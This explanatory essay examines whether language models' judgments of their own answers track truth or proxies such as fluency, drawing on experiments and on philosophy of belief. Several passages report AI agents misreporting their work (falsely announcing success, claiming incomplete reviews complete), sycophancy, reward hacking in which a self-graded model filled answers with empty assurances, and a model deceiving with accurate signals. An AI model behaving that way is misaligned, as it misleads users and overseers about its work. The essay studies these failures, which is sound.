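# Whether language models' self-evaluation tracks truth or only learned proxies

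## What it means for a model to check its own answer

Self-evaluation is a language model's assessment of whether its own answer is correct. Developers rely on these assessments because they take few resources and are often right. It is harder to tell whether a correct assessment depends on the answer being true or on something that usually accompanies true answers.

A user asks a model for 14 × 14. The model writes that 14 × 10 is 140 and 14 × 4 is 57, so the answer is 197. The user asks whether this is correct, and the model answers "yes". In fact 14 × 4 is 56, and the product is 196.

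At least four processes could have produced that "yes". The model may have multiplied again and made the same mistake. It may have responded to how the working looks, since it splits the problem as a textbook would and its last step is correct. It may have hardly used the answer. A model that rarely gets sums this easy wrong can approve every answer to them and usually be right. Or it may have said "yes" because the answer was its own. If the model had written 196, all four processes would also have led to "yes", so a correct verdict on a correct answer is little evidence of which process produced it.

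A verdict tracks truth if it would change with the correctness of the answer even when other cues stayed the same. A proxy is a cue, such as fluency, that usually but not always goes with correctness. Although recalculation failed here, it is the only one of the four processes that depends on the value of 14 × 14.

Experiments have found models using proxies to check answers. The closest to the 14 × 14 case is in *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025), which gave four small models word problems with a worked solution and had them judge the solution valid or invalid. When the working said 5 + 8 = 16 but the last sentence said 13 apples, the models' average accuracies ranged from about 60% to 99%. When the last sentence also said 16, the accuracy of one model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, was about 12%, and the others also did poorly. Yet all four computed such sums correctly every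 time. The check compared the digits in the working with the digits in the last sentence. These were tiny models from 2024, so the result shows that such a check can exist but is little evidence of how common it is in larger models.

Whether a model corrects an error can also depend on whose turn the error appears in. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the statement that 1 + 1 is 3 either in the user's message or in the model's own turn. One model corrected the error in the user's message but not in its own turn. Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, moving an error from the user's turn to the model's reduced the rate at which they reached the right answer despite the error by an average of 64.5%. The experimenter planted the errors in both places, so the drop came from the text's position in the conversation rather than from who wrote it.

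In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had the open model Qwen3-8B grade its own answers to factual questions, of which 23.2% were right. The model approved 57.8% of all the answers when it saw the answer alone and 88.0% when it also saw the reasoning. Its approval rate for wrong answers rose from about half to about 86%. For a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seeing the reasoning lowered the approval rate on the same answers from 43.0% to 18.8%, so fluent reasoning that misleads one judge can serve as evidence for another.

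### Probabilities, activations and training

A language model handles text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Suppose that after "14 × 14 = 19" the model gives "6" a probability of 0.7 and "7" a probability of 0.2. It will then write 197 about one time in five, even though 196 is more probable.

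The logarithms of these probabilities, added up over the tokens of an answer, give the answer's log-probability:

log P(answer) = Σ log P(token | all the text before it)

The probability a model assigns to its own answer can measure its confidence without the model having to state it. This measure is less reliable than it looks because it depends on the preceding text. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) scored the same answers from five open models in different contexts. The average probability per token was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

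The model computes these probabilities from the incoming text through a stack of layers, each of which passes long lists of numbers, called activations, to the next. Researchers can record activations and alter them to see what changes in the output. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did both in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). It found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and one that determines its last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. A model's account of a calculation can therefore differ from the calculation, and a model that writes "I have checked this" may be misreporting what it did in the same way.

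A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to predict a label, such as "correct" or "incorrect". Researchers fit the weights on examples with known labels, then test the probe on new ones. Bertolazzi and colleagues trained a probe to predict the true sum. It succeeded only in the higher layers, but the model compared digits in the middle ones, so the check ran before the result was ready. When they copied activations from a high layer back into a low one, the smallest model became far better at catching the consistent errors. This intervention matters because a probe alone shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it.

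Training shapes how a model checks its own answers, and it happens in stages. In the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. It does well when it continues a text as the writer would have. When a writer says "yes, that's right" after a worked sum, the sum is presumably right in most cases, and it also looks right. Nothing in this stage forces the model to distinguish between being right and looking right.

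The next stage is training on human preferences, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare responses, and the training makes the kind they prefer more likely. The responses they prefer may be incorrect. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, list sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, among the biases that preference data introduce.

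A third kind of training uses answers that a program can check. The model attempts a problem, the program compares the result with an answer key or runs a test suite, and correct attempts earn a reward. The reward depends directly on whether the answer is correct, so it ties the model's verdicts on its own work to correctness only so far as checking along the way helps the model get the answer right. There is some sign that it does. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However", which often introduce a correction, in the data used for training. The median count was zero in ordinary sets of example responses, but 30 and 170 in two large sets written by models trained to reason.

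### Ways of asking

The classic method is P(True), which Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The prompt repeats the question, shows 197 as the proposed answer, offers the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and stops just before the letter. The score is the probability the model assigns to "(A)". With their largest model, answers that scored above 0.5 were right far more often than its answers in general. Showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them helped, though less so for long answers. The format is still in use, although those models are obsolete.

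A plain yes-or-no verdict is the word the model writes in answer to the same question. This method works with commercial models whose probabilities are unavailable, but it discards the degree of confidence, since a P(True) of 0.51 and one of 0.99 would normally both come out as "yes".

Verbal confidence restores the degree of certainty by having the model state it. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), the model rates its confidence from 0, "completely unsure", to 100, "absolutely certain". Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, also tried a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey of systems that divide questions among models, distinguishes requesting the answer and confidence together from requesting confidence in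 a second step. Only the second method gives the model a separate step in which to review its answer.

Methods of measuring a model's confidence in its answer may not be interchangeable. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared P(True) and verbal confidence on the same 99 trivia questions. P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than verbal confidence did for Claude Sonnet 5, while the reverse was true for DeepSeek Flash. DeepSeek's average P(True) was 0.776, although 90.9% of its answers were right. Rewording the request while keeping the answer fixed moved the scores for between 4% and 9% of answers across a cut-off of 0.8. Each model made fewer than ten errors, so a larger test could easily change the ranking of methods, but the effect of rewording does not depend on those few errors.

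The forms of self-evaluation also differ in how much they change when an answer is presented as the model's own. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved an answer from the user's message into the model's turn, P(True) rose by about 16 points on average across six open models, while the confidence the models stated in words rose by about 27.

Another approach has the model choose among several candidates, say 195, 196 and 197. This is easier than it seems, because the model only has to rank the options, not decide whether any of them is right. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply. A related method draws several answers and measures how well they agree, without asking the model to evaluate them. Agreement can mislead, because a model can make the same mistake every time. DeepSeek made nine errors in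 the trivia test, and for four of them, three further attempts all gave the same wrong answer.

Finally, a prompt can ask for a written critique before the verdict. The model can use the critique to redo the multiplication, but it may not. *C2-Faith* (2026) examined o4-mini's written judgments of reasoning steps that the experimenters had tampered with. When o4-mini caught the flaw, it tended to write that the step "does not follow" or contradicted something earlier, but when it missed the flaw, it wrote phrases like "a valid next step", which affirm the step without testing it.

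An instruction can push a model to work through the question when it checks an answer. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), judges that first had to answer the question themselves rejected 13% more of the wrong answers that came with persuasive explanations. Judges that were simply told to be conservative rejected 25% more, so some of the 13% gain may reflect a greater readiness to reject answers in general.

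### Where the verdicts go

Many systems act on these verdicts without a person checking them first, for example to select training data. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which a model generates training data, filters it, learns from what remains and revises its own answers, with automatic evaluation throughout. If 197 passes the filter, the model trains on that wrong sum in the next round.

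Another use is abstaining, where the model declines to answer when its confidence is low. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, showed that models do this of their own accord. They gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with an option to decline, and shifted its activations towards the pattern typical of high or low confidence. The model declined less often when they raised its confidence and more often when they lowered it. This shows that the confidence signal affects behaviour, but not that it tracks correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), the verbal confidence of four models predicted whether they would later stand by an answer much better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

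Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, have to judge when they are finished. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents controlled a robot and announced success or failure without seeing the official result. One model, Astra, wrongly announced success in 15% of its failed attempts, and two set-ups using Anthropic's Opus did so in 27% and 34% of theirs. A case in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) resembles the 14 × 14 example. An agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the work and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the work to a different place from the one in the request. Passing the tests was evidence about the changes, but not about whether they had been delivered to the right place.

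An agent can sometimes check its report against a record of what it did, without judging the quality of its work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve current models to review sets of files and counted a file as covered if the agent had seen at least one line unique to it. In 67.9% of runs, the agent missed at least one file. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed in its final report that the review was complete or didn't mention the gap, although its context contained a record of which files it had opened.

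The verdict can also serve as the reward in training. A proxy does the most damage here because training reinforces whatever raises the reward. Rentschler and Roberts trained a small model on school mathematics and rewarded it according to the probability that it would answer "Yes" to the question "Is the answer correct?" At first this worked about as well as training with an answer key, and accuracy rose from roughly 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become full of empty assurances that the answer must be right, and the model, acting as judge, approved them. Averaging the verdicts of several models did not prevent the collapse, but showing the judge the true answer in 1% of cases largely did.

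Other rewards drawn from the model itself have failed in a similar way. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that rewarding a model for its own certainty led to collapse in every setting tried. Rewarding a model for matching its own most common answer worked only for models specialised in mathematics.

Rentschler and Roberts could detect the collapse because school mathematics problems have known answers. Yang and colleagues attribute the interest in self-improvement to fields where such outside checks are limited, because expert labels cost too much or because the model is about as good as the people who would correct it. In such a field, the reward would have risen in the same way, but the researchers would have had no accuracy measurements to show that the answers were getting worse.

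## What it would be for a verdict to be regulated by truth

The early verdicts in Rentschler and Roberts's training run were accurate, but this did not indicate that a collapse would follow, because accuracy measures only how often verdicts are right. Philosophers who study knowledge and belief have worked for decades on what makes verdicts right, and they distinguish three properties that a good verdict could have.

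A process is reliable if most of its verdicts are right. Tracking also requires that a verdict would change if the correctness of the answer changed, and not otherwise. A verdict is regulated by truth if the process that forms and revises it exists because it yields true verdicts. A stopped clock, a thermometer and a student who has learned what examiners like show how a process can have one of these properties without another.

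### Reliability and tracking

How reliable a model's verdicts are depends on which cases it judges. Suppose a model gets 95% of two-digit multiplications right and approves every answer it gives. Its verdicts are right 95% of the time, even though it catches none of its errors. On four-digit problems, of which it solves 40%, approving every answer makes its verdicts right only 40% of the time.

Robert Nozick built a theory of knowledge that excludes lucky hits of this kind. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Explanations*, an entry on his 1981 book of that name, lists four conditions for a person to know a proposition p:

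1. p is true.
2. The person believes p.
3. If p were not true, the person would not believe it.
4. If p were true, the person would believe it.

Philosophers call the third condition sensitivity and the fourth adherence, and a belief that meets both tracks the truth. The word "if" in these conditions refers to nearby situations, which differ from the actual one only as much as the "if" clause requires. The stopped clock fails sensitivity, because at two o'clock a person relying on it would still have believed it was three. A model that approves every answer fails in the same way. A model that rejects every answer meets sensitivity, since it never approves a wrong one, but fails adherence.

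Nozick then had to hold fixed the method by which a person forms a belief when asking what they would have believed if things had been different. For example, a grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. Had he been ill, her family would have told her he was fine, and she would have believed them. She still seems to know that he is well, because she found out by looking, and looking would also have shown her if he were ill.

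The amendment matters for language models, which may check answers in several ways. But it raises what philosophers call the generality problem, which is that one process fits many descriptions. A model that approves the answer 197 because the working also ends in 197 can be described as checking a sum or as comparing two numbers on the page. Its method may catch most errors if we describe it as checking a sum, but if we describe it as comparing two numbers, it can't catch any error that the working and the answer share.

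Arithmetic needs a further adjustment. There is no nearby situation in which 14 × 14 is anything but 196, so it doesn't help to ask what the model would say if the product were different. But the model's answer could easily have been different, since a model that wrote 196 in one sample might have written 197 in another. The proposition to track is therefore "the answer given is correct", and the nearby situation in which it is false is one where the same model samples a wrong answer.

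Nozick's conditions are also more lenient than the definition of tracking used here. In the nearest case where a model's answer is wrong, its working may be messier too, so a verdict based only on neatness would change along with the truth and pass Nozick's test. That verdict fails the definition used here, which separates truth from the cues that usually accompany it by comparing right and wrong answers that are equally neat and alike in other cues. Such cases can be rare or artificial, though, and a verdict that fails on them may still serve well in ordinary use.

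A thermometer tracks the truth better than the clock does, because it reads 20 degrees in a room at 20 degrees and would have read 15 if the room had been at 15. In direct sunlight, though, it measures the temperature of its own heated glass instead of the air's. It tracks air temperature only within a range of conditions, and someone who has only used a thermometer indoors may not know where that range ends.

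### Regulation

A thermometer's readings match the temperature because its maker selected for that match, by choosing the liquid, marking the scale and throwing away the thermometers that read wrongly. Ice on a pond also varies with the temperature, at least around freezing point, but nobody put it there to inform anyone.

*Doxastic Deliberation* (Shah and Velleman, 2005) applies a similar idea to belief, using "regulation" to mean the way an attitude is "formed, revised, and extinguished". People adopt an assumption because it helps an argument and drop it when it stops helping, but they form and keep beliefs in response to evidence. *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* (2011), a Harvard course handout on Velleman's earlier work, describes two ways truth can regulate what a person accepts. The person may intend to accept a claim only if it is true, or a cognitive system may regulate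 acceptance without any intention, provided natural selection, education or training designed it to accept only truths. The second way is the one that could apply to a language model, since it requires a history and a mechanism but no conscious purpose.

A companion handout, Harvard's *Truth as the Standard of Correctness for Belief* (2011), distinguishes a strong reading of this control, on which truth-tracking mechanisms alone determine what someone believes, from a weak one, on which other influences also play a part. The strong reading implies, oddly, that wishful thinking never produces beliefs. The weak reading doesn't explain why, as Shah (2003) observed in *How Truth Governs Belief*, a person who asks whether to believe something can settle the question only by asking whether it is true, and not whether the belief would be pleasant. Similarly, a model asked "Is 197 correct?" should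 settle the question by asking whether 14 × 14 equals 197, and never by asking whether the user would like a yes.

Shah and Velleman keep the weak reading and add a separate rule that a belief is correct if and only if it is true, whatever produced it. Bird (2019) instead derives the standard of correctness from the function of the systems that produce beliefs. The separate rule is more useful for self-evaluation, because under it the "yes" to 197 is wrong because 197 is wrong, even if training shaped the model only to please. Being able to mark verdicts right or wrong against an answer key is therefore no evidence about the process that produced them.

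The student who has learned what examiners like is the hardest of the three cases. If the examiners are competent, most of the student's answers are right. The answers may even pass Nozick's test, because if the facts had been different, the examiners would have rewarded a different answer and the student would have learned that one. But the examiners' approval regulates these answers. If all the examiners share a mistake, the student repeats it. When a discovery overturns the textbook, the student changes the answer only once the marking scheme changes. A classmate who had learned the subject might give the same answers on every past paper but would change their mind for different reasons.

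The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* describes David Owens's objection that aiming at truth is not enough to make something a belief, since guesses aim at truth too. A guesser can weigh that aim against others, for example by guessing differently when one kind of mistake is worse. By contrast, a person offered a large reward for believing that today is not sunny has a reason to try to believe it, but cannot count the money as evidence about the weather.

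A model's verdict may be closer to a guess. The multimodal judges that were told to be conservative rejected more of the misleading answers, though the answers were the same. This is harmless if the instruction changes only the threshold for rejecting an answer. If it also changes the judge's estimate of how likely the answer is to be right, that estimate depends on something other than evidence. We cannot tell which happened from the verdicts alone, because both produce more rejections.

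Functional accounts of representation extend the idea of regulation from beliefs to internal states. On these accounts, what a state represents depends on what it was selected to do. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training can supply the necessary history of selection. Training keeps weight settings that reduce the model's errors, much as natural selection keeps traits that help an organism reproduce. Goldstein and Levinstein think it doesn't matter that mutations are random and weight adjustments are not, since both processes give a clear sense in which something can work well or badly.

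A history of selection may settle little about what a state represents. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of toads, whose perceptual states respond to small, dark, moving objects. These states spread because toads that had them caught more flies. On Karen Neander's account, as Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, the states represent small, dark, moving objects. One could also say that they represent flies, since flies fed the toads. The history fits both descriptions because the two went together in the toad's past. The same dispute can arise about a verdict that training favoured while correct answers and confident-sounding answers went together.

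### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can use this to argue that truth never regulates a model's verdicts. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training rewards some signal S, such as the approval of human raters.
2. S and truth differ in some cases.
3. Training produces sensitivity to what it rewards.
4. So S, and not truth, regulates the model's verdicts.

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that models trained only to predict text have no beliefs. It grants that such a model may represent the world, even accurately. But the function of the model's internal states is to predict text, so a false but simpler picture of the world would not be defective for that purpose if it predicted the text just as well. A false belief, by contrast, is defective however useful it is.

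Hofweber and colleagues do not extend the conclusion to all language models, and their reason bears on the premise that training rewards some signal S. Models in everyday use go through several kinds of training, and one of them may reward truthfulness. If so, being true becomes part of the function of the model's internal states. Training on true text could have the same effect, they say, but only if developers selected the text for being true. They concede that human feedback may train a model only to match what the raters believe.

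The premise is also incomplete, because much of training rewards a model's answers and not its verdicts on them. This weakens the sceptic's argument but gives no reason to trust the verdicts, since training may never have corrected them.

The premise that S and truth differ looks weakest when S comes from a proof checker, a program that accepts a formal proof only if every line follows by the rules. It accepts no false theorem unless it has a bug or the axioms are faulty. The main remaining gap is that the formal statement may not express what the mathematician meant.

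A test suite leaves a wider gap between S and truth. Suppose fifty tests check a program meant to sort lists of numbers, and none of the lists contains the same number twice. A program that sorts the list but also deletes duplicates will pass all fifty. But the sceptic needs to show more than that such a gap exists. If no program in training ever deleted duplicates, then S and truth agreed on every training case, and the reward favoured neither over the other. What the model learned would depend on other things, such as which pattern was easier to learn. The sceptic's argument is strong only if S and truth differed during training and the reward matched S, as when raters prefer a persuasive wrong answer to a clumsy right one.

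Even a perfect S covers only some of what people ask. For example, a reward from a proof checker is not direct evidence of how the same model will judge its own summary of a contract.

The premise that training produces sensitivity to what it rewards has drawn the most discussion. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply to critics who hold that a system trained only to predict words cannot be sensitive to truth. They compare it to an investor who cares only about profit but still has beliefs about companies, because accurate beliefs are how she makes the profit. Likewise, distinguishing true from false may be a good way to predict the next word. Most texts that contain "14 × 14 =" continue with 196, so a model that can multiply will predict them better than one that cannot. Distinguishing true from false can also help a model win approval, since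 raters who know a subject tend to prefer right answers.

The reply shows that a model could track truth, and Levinstein and Herrmann claim no more than that. They call whether a model does so a largely empirical question, and point to work on situations where true beliefs bring no advantage. In some models of evolution, organisms do better if they misperceive the payoffs of an encounter. In others, they do better by acting in a fixed way than by learning from their surroundings.

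Self-evaluation can be a situation of the second kind. Take again the model that gets 95% of its sums right, and give it a check that detects 90% of wrong answers but also flags 10% of right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 are wrong and the check flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 right answers. So when it flags an answer, the chance that the answer is wrong is

45 / (45 + 95) ≈ 32%

A model that followed the check would be right 90% of the time, while one that ignored it and always said "yes" would be right 95% of the time. Training that rewarded accurate verdicts on such problems would therefore teach the model to ignore a fairly good check. The reward here depends directly on whether the verdict is true, so the model loses sensitivity because of the mix of problems, not because of a flaw in the reward.

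Even if the sceptic's premises all hold, they do not support the words "and not truth" in the conclusion. On the weak reading of regulation, truth and something else can both influence the same belief. Harvard's handout gives the example of people whose minds incline them to see predators where there are none, or to overestimate their own popularity. Velleman replies that these are still beliefs, because they also respond to signs of the truth, however imperfectly. A model's verdicts could likewise respond to both approval and evidence when the two conflict, and the balance could differ between a sum and a poem the user is proud of. The argument gives a reason to expect some influence from S, especially where S and truth differed in training, but it cannot establish how large that influence is.

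### Every check works through cues

A different critic would reject the contrast between truth and proxies altogether, because no person or machine could track truth if that meant responding to it with nothing in between. A thermometer tracks temperature through the expansion of a liquid, and eyes detect objects through light. Someone rechecking 14 times 14 relies on marks on paper and remembered times tables, and a proof checker only compares strings of symbols. Hofweber and colleagues mention the old philosophical worry that perception may connect people only to how things appear.

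The critic is right that every check uses cues, but cues differ in how they depend on the truth. If someone changes 56 to 57 in the working for 14 × 14, redoing the multiplication will expose the error, while the layout will look as tidy as before. Levinstein and Herrmann use a well-known example from image recognition, in which a program learns to tell cows from camels using photographs where every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. The program may learn to classify the animals by the ground, and then it will call a cow on sand a camel. The animal's shape is also only a cue, and a good statue of a cow would fool a program that relied on it. But a cow keeps its shape when it walks onto sand, so shape can still distinguish it from a camel there.

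A cue is also less useful as a check if it fails in the same cases as the answer it is meant to check. If a model gets 14 × 14 wrong because it takes 14 × 4 to be 57, repeating the calculation may repeat the slip, and the check would then agree with the error. Working out 15 × 15 − 15 − 14 = 196 uses different facts and would expose the error. This makes the second method more useful as a check, even if both are equally reliable on their own.

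The question of whether a model responds to truth or to a proxy has no answer until someone names the cues. Experiments can test which cues a verdict depends on and when those cues stop tracking correctness. A cue that fails only in contrived cases may be good enough for most purposes, but one that fails on every well-written wrong answer is useless for catching the errors that people miss.

### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

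In a later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask when a pattern in a model's activations counts as a belief. Their conditions are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A pattern can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief. In self-evaluation, the relevant belief is that the candidate answer is correct.

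Accuracy means that the pattern mostly matches the truth on questions where the model should have true beliefs. Someone interpreting an unknown language would start with sentences about whether it is raining before trying ones about monetary policy. Similarly, a pattern that marks answers as correct should at least separate right answers from wrong ones on simple sums and capital cities.

On questions with undisputed answers, it is hard to tell whether a verdict tracks truth, because many other properties coincide with truth there. Levinstein and Herrmann list several, including being true and easy to verify online, being commonly believed, and being accepted by scientists. When they added the word "not" to statements, probes that had looked accurate on plain statements did badly. In self-evaluation, a verdict could also track other properties, such as being the answer the model usually gives.

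Coherence concerns how judgments fit together. A model that takes 196 to be the product of 14 and 14 should not also approve 197. It should give the same verdict when someone rewords the question, and it should not be more confident in a two-part answer than in either part. To apply this to degrees of confidence, one needs a number for how strongly a model holds something. Hofweber and colleagues propose asking the model whether p is the case and comparing the probabilities it gives to all the ways of agreeing and disagreeing:

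strength of belief in p = P(agree) / (P(agree) + P(disagree))

Suppose a model is asked whether 197 is correct, and it gives a total probability of 0.6 to replies such as "yes" and "indeed", 0.2 to replies such as "no", and the rest to evasions. Its strength of belief that 197 is correct is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. If the model is coherent, the same calculation for "Is 197 incorrect?" should give 0.25. Some models fail this condition, as the rise in P(True) for answers in the model's own turn showed.

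A tester can check a model's coherence without an answer key, which makes coherence an attractive test for hard questions. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a model should not be confident of both. However, coherence alone does not show that a model is judging truth. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the probabilities of any statement and its negation add up to 1. Suppose a model judged whether an answer was "correct and fluent" when asked if it was right, and whether it was "incorrect or not fluent" when asked if it was wrong. Because the second statement is the negation of the first, the model would be perfectly coherent, but it would still reject right answers for being clumsy. A model that judged only fluency would be easier to detect, because it would approve both 196 and 197 as answers to the same question whenever they were equally well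 written.

Uniformity requires one representation that works the same way across subjects. If a pattern that marks correct sums also marks correct dates and code, a researcher has some reason to use it on questions whose answers nobody knows. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against uniformity from work by Marks and Tegmark, in which even positive and negated statements about cities seemed to need different directions in the activations.

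Self-evaluation probably also relies on different checks in different areas, because a model can redo a sum but has only its memory to check the birthplace of a minor composer without looking it up. Separate checks might track truth well enough in each area. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, though without a single representation of them, and they describe uniformity as a practical requirement. Uniformity is a weaker sign of truth-tracking than the other conditions, but anyone who wants to rely on verdicts in a field without answer keys needs it most.

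Use means that the model relies on the pattern when it produces its output. Levinstein and Herrmann show why this is needed with the example of an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. His nephew reverses every tip and forecasts very well. The reversed tips carry real information about the market, but the uncle doesn't believe them, because he buys shares according to his original tips. A probe can similarly extract true information from a model that the model never acts on.

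We can test whether a model relies on an internal pattern by altering the pattern and watching what changes. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine pushing a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then recommends taking a newspaper into the rain instead of an umbrella, it was relying on that representation. For self-evaluation, pushing the pattern for "this answer is correct" towards falsity should turn a "yes" into a "no", and ideally also lead the model to revise the answer or decline to give it. When Kumaran and colleagues altered a model's confidence in this way, its readiness to decline changed with it.

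That result also shows why use is not sufficient, since a model can rely on a signal that is wrong, as the small models did when they compared digits in the working with digits in the last sentence. A model can also use an accurate signal to deceive. Herrmann and Levinstein note that accurate beliefs help a deceiver as much as an honest speaker. A model could contain an accurate signal that 197 is wrong, use it to work out what would please the user, and say "yes".

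Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions apply only to what a model believes at one moment and leave open how its beliefs should change. Regulation in Shah and Velleman's sense also covers revision, so a full test would have to cover it too. Suppose a model has just approved 197. It should withdraw its approval if the user points out that 14 × 4 is 56. If the user only sounds disappointed, it should keep its approval, even though the answer is wrong, until something prompts it to check the sum again.

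## Measuring how accurate self-evaluation is

Accuracy looks like the easiest of Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions to test. A researcher can compare a model's verdicts on its own answers with an answer key and count how many are right. However, the same verdicts can look good under one scoring method and poor under another.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, put 7,227 trivia questions to Gemma 3 27B. They then showed the model each of its answers and had it say whether the answer was correct. Gemma had answered 75.5% of the questions correctly. It approved 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. For every 1,000 answers, that makes:

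| | Gemma says "yes" | Gemma says "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 740 | 15 | 755 |
| Wrong answers | 167 | 78 | 245 |
| Total | 907 | 93 | 1,000 |

### Counting verdicts

The simplest measure is the share of verdicts that are right:

verdict accuracy = (740 + 78) / 1,000 ≈ 82%

This sounds respectable until one compares it with the 75.5% that Gemma would have scored by always saying "yes". The figure also hides what kind of mistakes the model makes. Of Gemma's 182 wrong verdicts, 167 are approvals of wrong answers and only 15 are rejections of right ones. Two rates keep these mistakes apart:

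true positive rate = right answers approved / all right answers = 740 / 755 ≈ 98%

false positive rate = wrong answers approved / all wrong answers = 167 / 245 ≈ 68%

Neither rate means much alone, since a model that always says "yes" has a true positive rate of 100%. Even together, they don't tell a user how far to trust a "yes". For that, the user needs the precision:

precision = right answers approved / all answers approved = 740 / 907 ≈ 82%

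Precision and verdict accuracy are nearly equal here by coincidence. A "yes" from Gemma should raise a user's estimate that an answer is right from 75.5% to about 82%. A "no" is rare but more informative, because 78 of the 93 answers Gemma rejected are wrong.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, subtract the accuracy of all answers from the precision and call the result verifier gain:

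verifier gain = precision − accuracy of all answers = 81.6% − 75.5% ≈ 6 points

They designed the gain for systems that draw new answers until a checker approves one. They reason that with unlimited attempts, the accuracy of the approved answers approaches the checker's precision. In their tests, which allowed up to ten attempts, the gain predicted the actual improvement well. Gemma's six-point gain means something different, because Kumaran and colleagues had the model always choose the most probable next token, so asking again would have produced the same answer. Six points is the gain a user would get by discarding the 93 rejected answers and keeping the rest.

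Precision, accuracy and gain all depend on how hard the questions are. The next table keeps Gemma's approval rates of 98% and 68% and changes only the share of answers that are right:

| Answers that are right | Verdict accuracy | Precision | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 51.8% | 38.2% | 8.2 points |
| 75.5% | 81.8% | 81.6% | 6.1 points |
| 95% | 94.7% | 96.5% | 1.5 points |

The check has the highest accuracy and the smallest gain on the easiest questions. So as a model gets better at answering, its gain can shrink even if it checks its answers as well as before. A model that is right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points.

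### Sensitivity and bias

Gemma may approve two thirds of its errors because it can't distinguish them from correct answers. Or it may partly distinguish them, but approve an answer unless the evidence against it is strong. Signal detection theory, which comes from research on human perception, separates these explanations.

The theory assumes that each answer gives the model some amount of evidence that it is right. Right answers usually give more than wrong ones, but the two groups form overlapping bell curves. The model says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas:

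d′ = z(true positive rate) − z(false positive rate)

c = −½ × [z(true positive rate) + z(false positive rate)]

The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve. A share of 50% has a z of 0, while 98% has a z of about 2.054 and 68% has a z of about 0.468. For Gemma, then:

d′ = 2.054 − 0.468 ≈ 1.59

c = −½ × (2.054 + 0.468) ≈ −1.26

If Gemma could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, d′ would be 0. The negative c means that Gemma's threshold lies below the midpoint, so it is biased towards "yes".

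Kumaran and colleagues report a d′ of 1.67 and a c of −1.34. Most of the difference comes from rounding, because z changes quickly near 100%. A true positive rate of 98.5% instead of 98% would raise z from 2.05 to 2.17. The published values imply approval rates of about 98.5% and 69.3%. Rounding alone doesn't explain the false positive rate of 68%, but the appendix counts 540 rejections among 1,764 wrong answers, so 69.4% were approved, which fits the published values. The wording can be more confusing than the numbers, because Kumaran and colleagues call Gemma's criterion "strongly conservative", whereas *Sensitivity or Criterion?* uses "conservative" for a positive c, which means a reluctance to say "yes".

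Gemma's gain is small partly because it says "yes" too readily, and its verdict accuracy understates the effect. If its sensitivity stayed at 1.67 but its threshold moved to the midpoint (c = 0), it would approve about 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Verdict accuracy would fall slightly, from 82% to 80%, but precision would rise to 92% and the gain would almost triple, from 6 points to 17.

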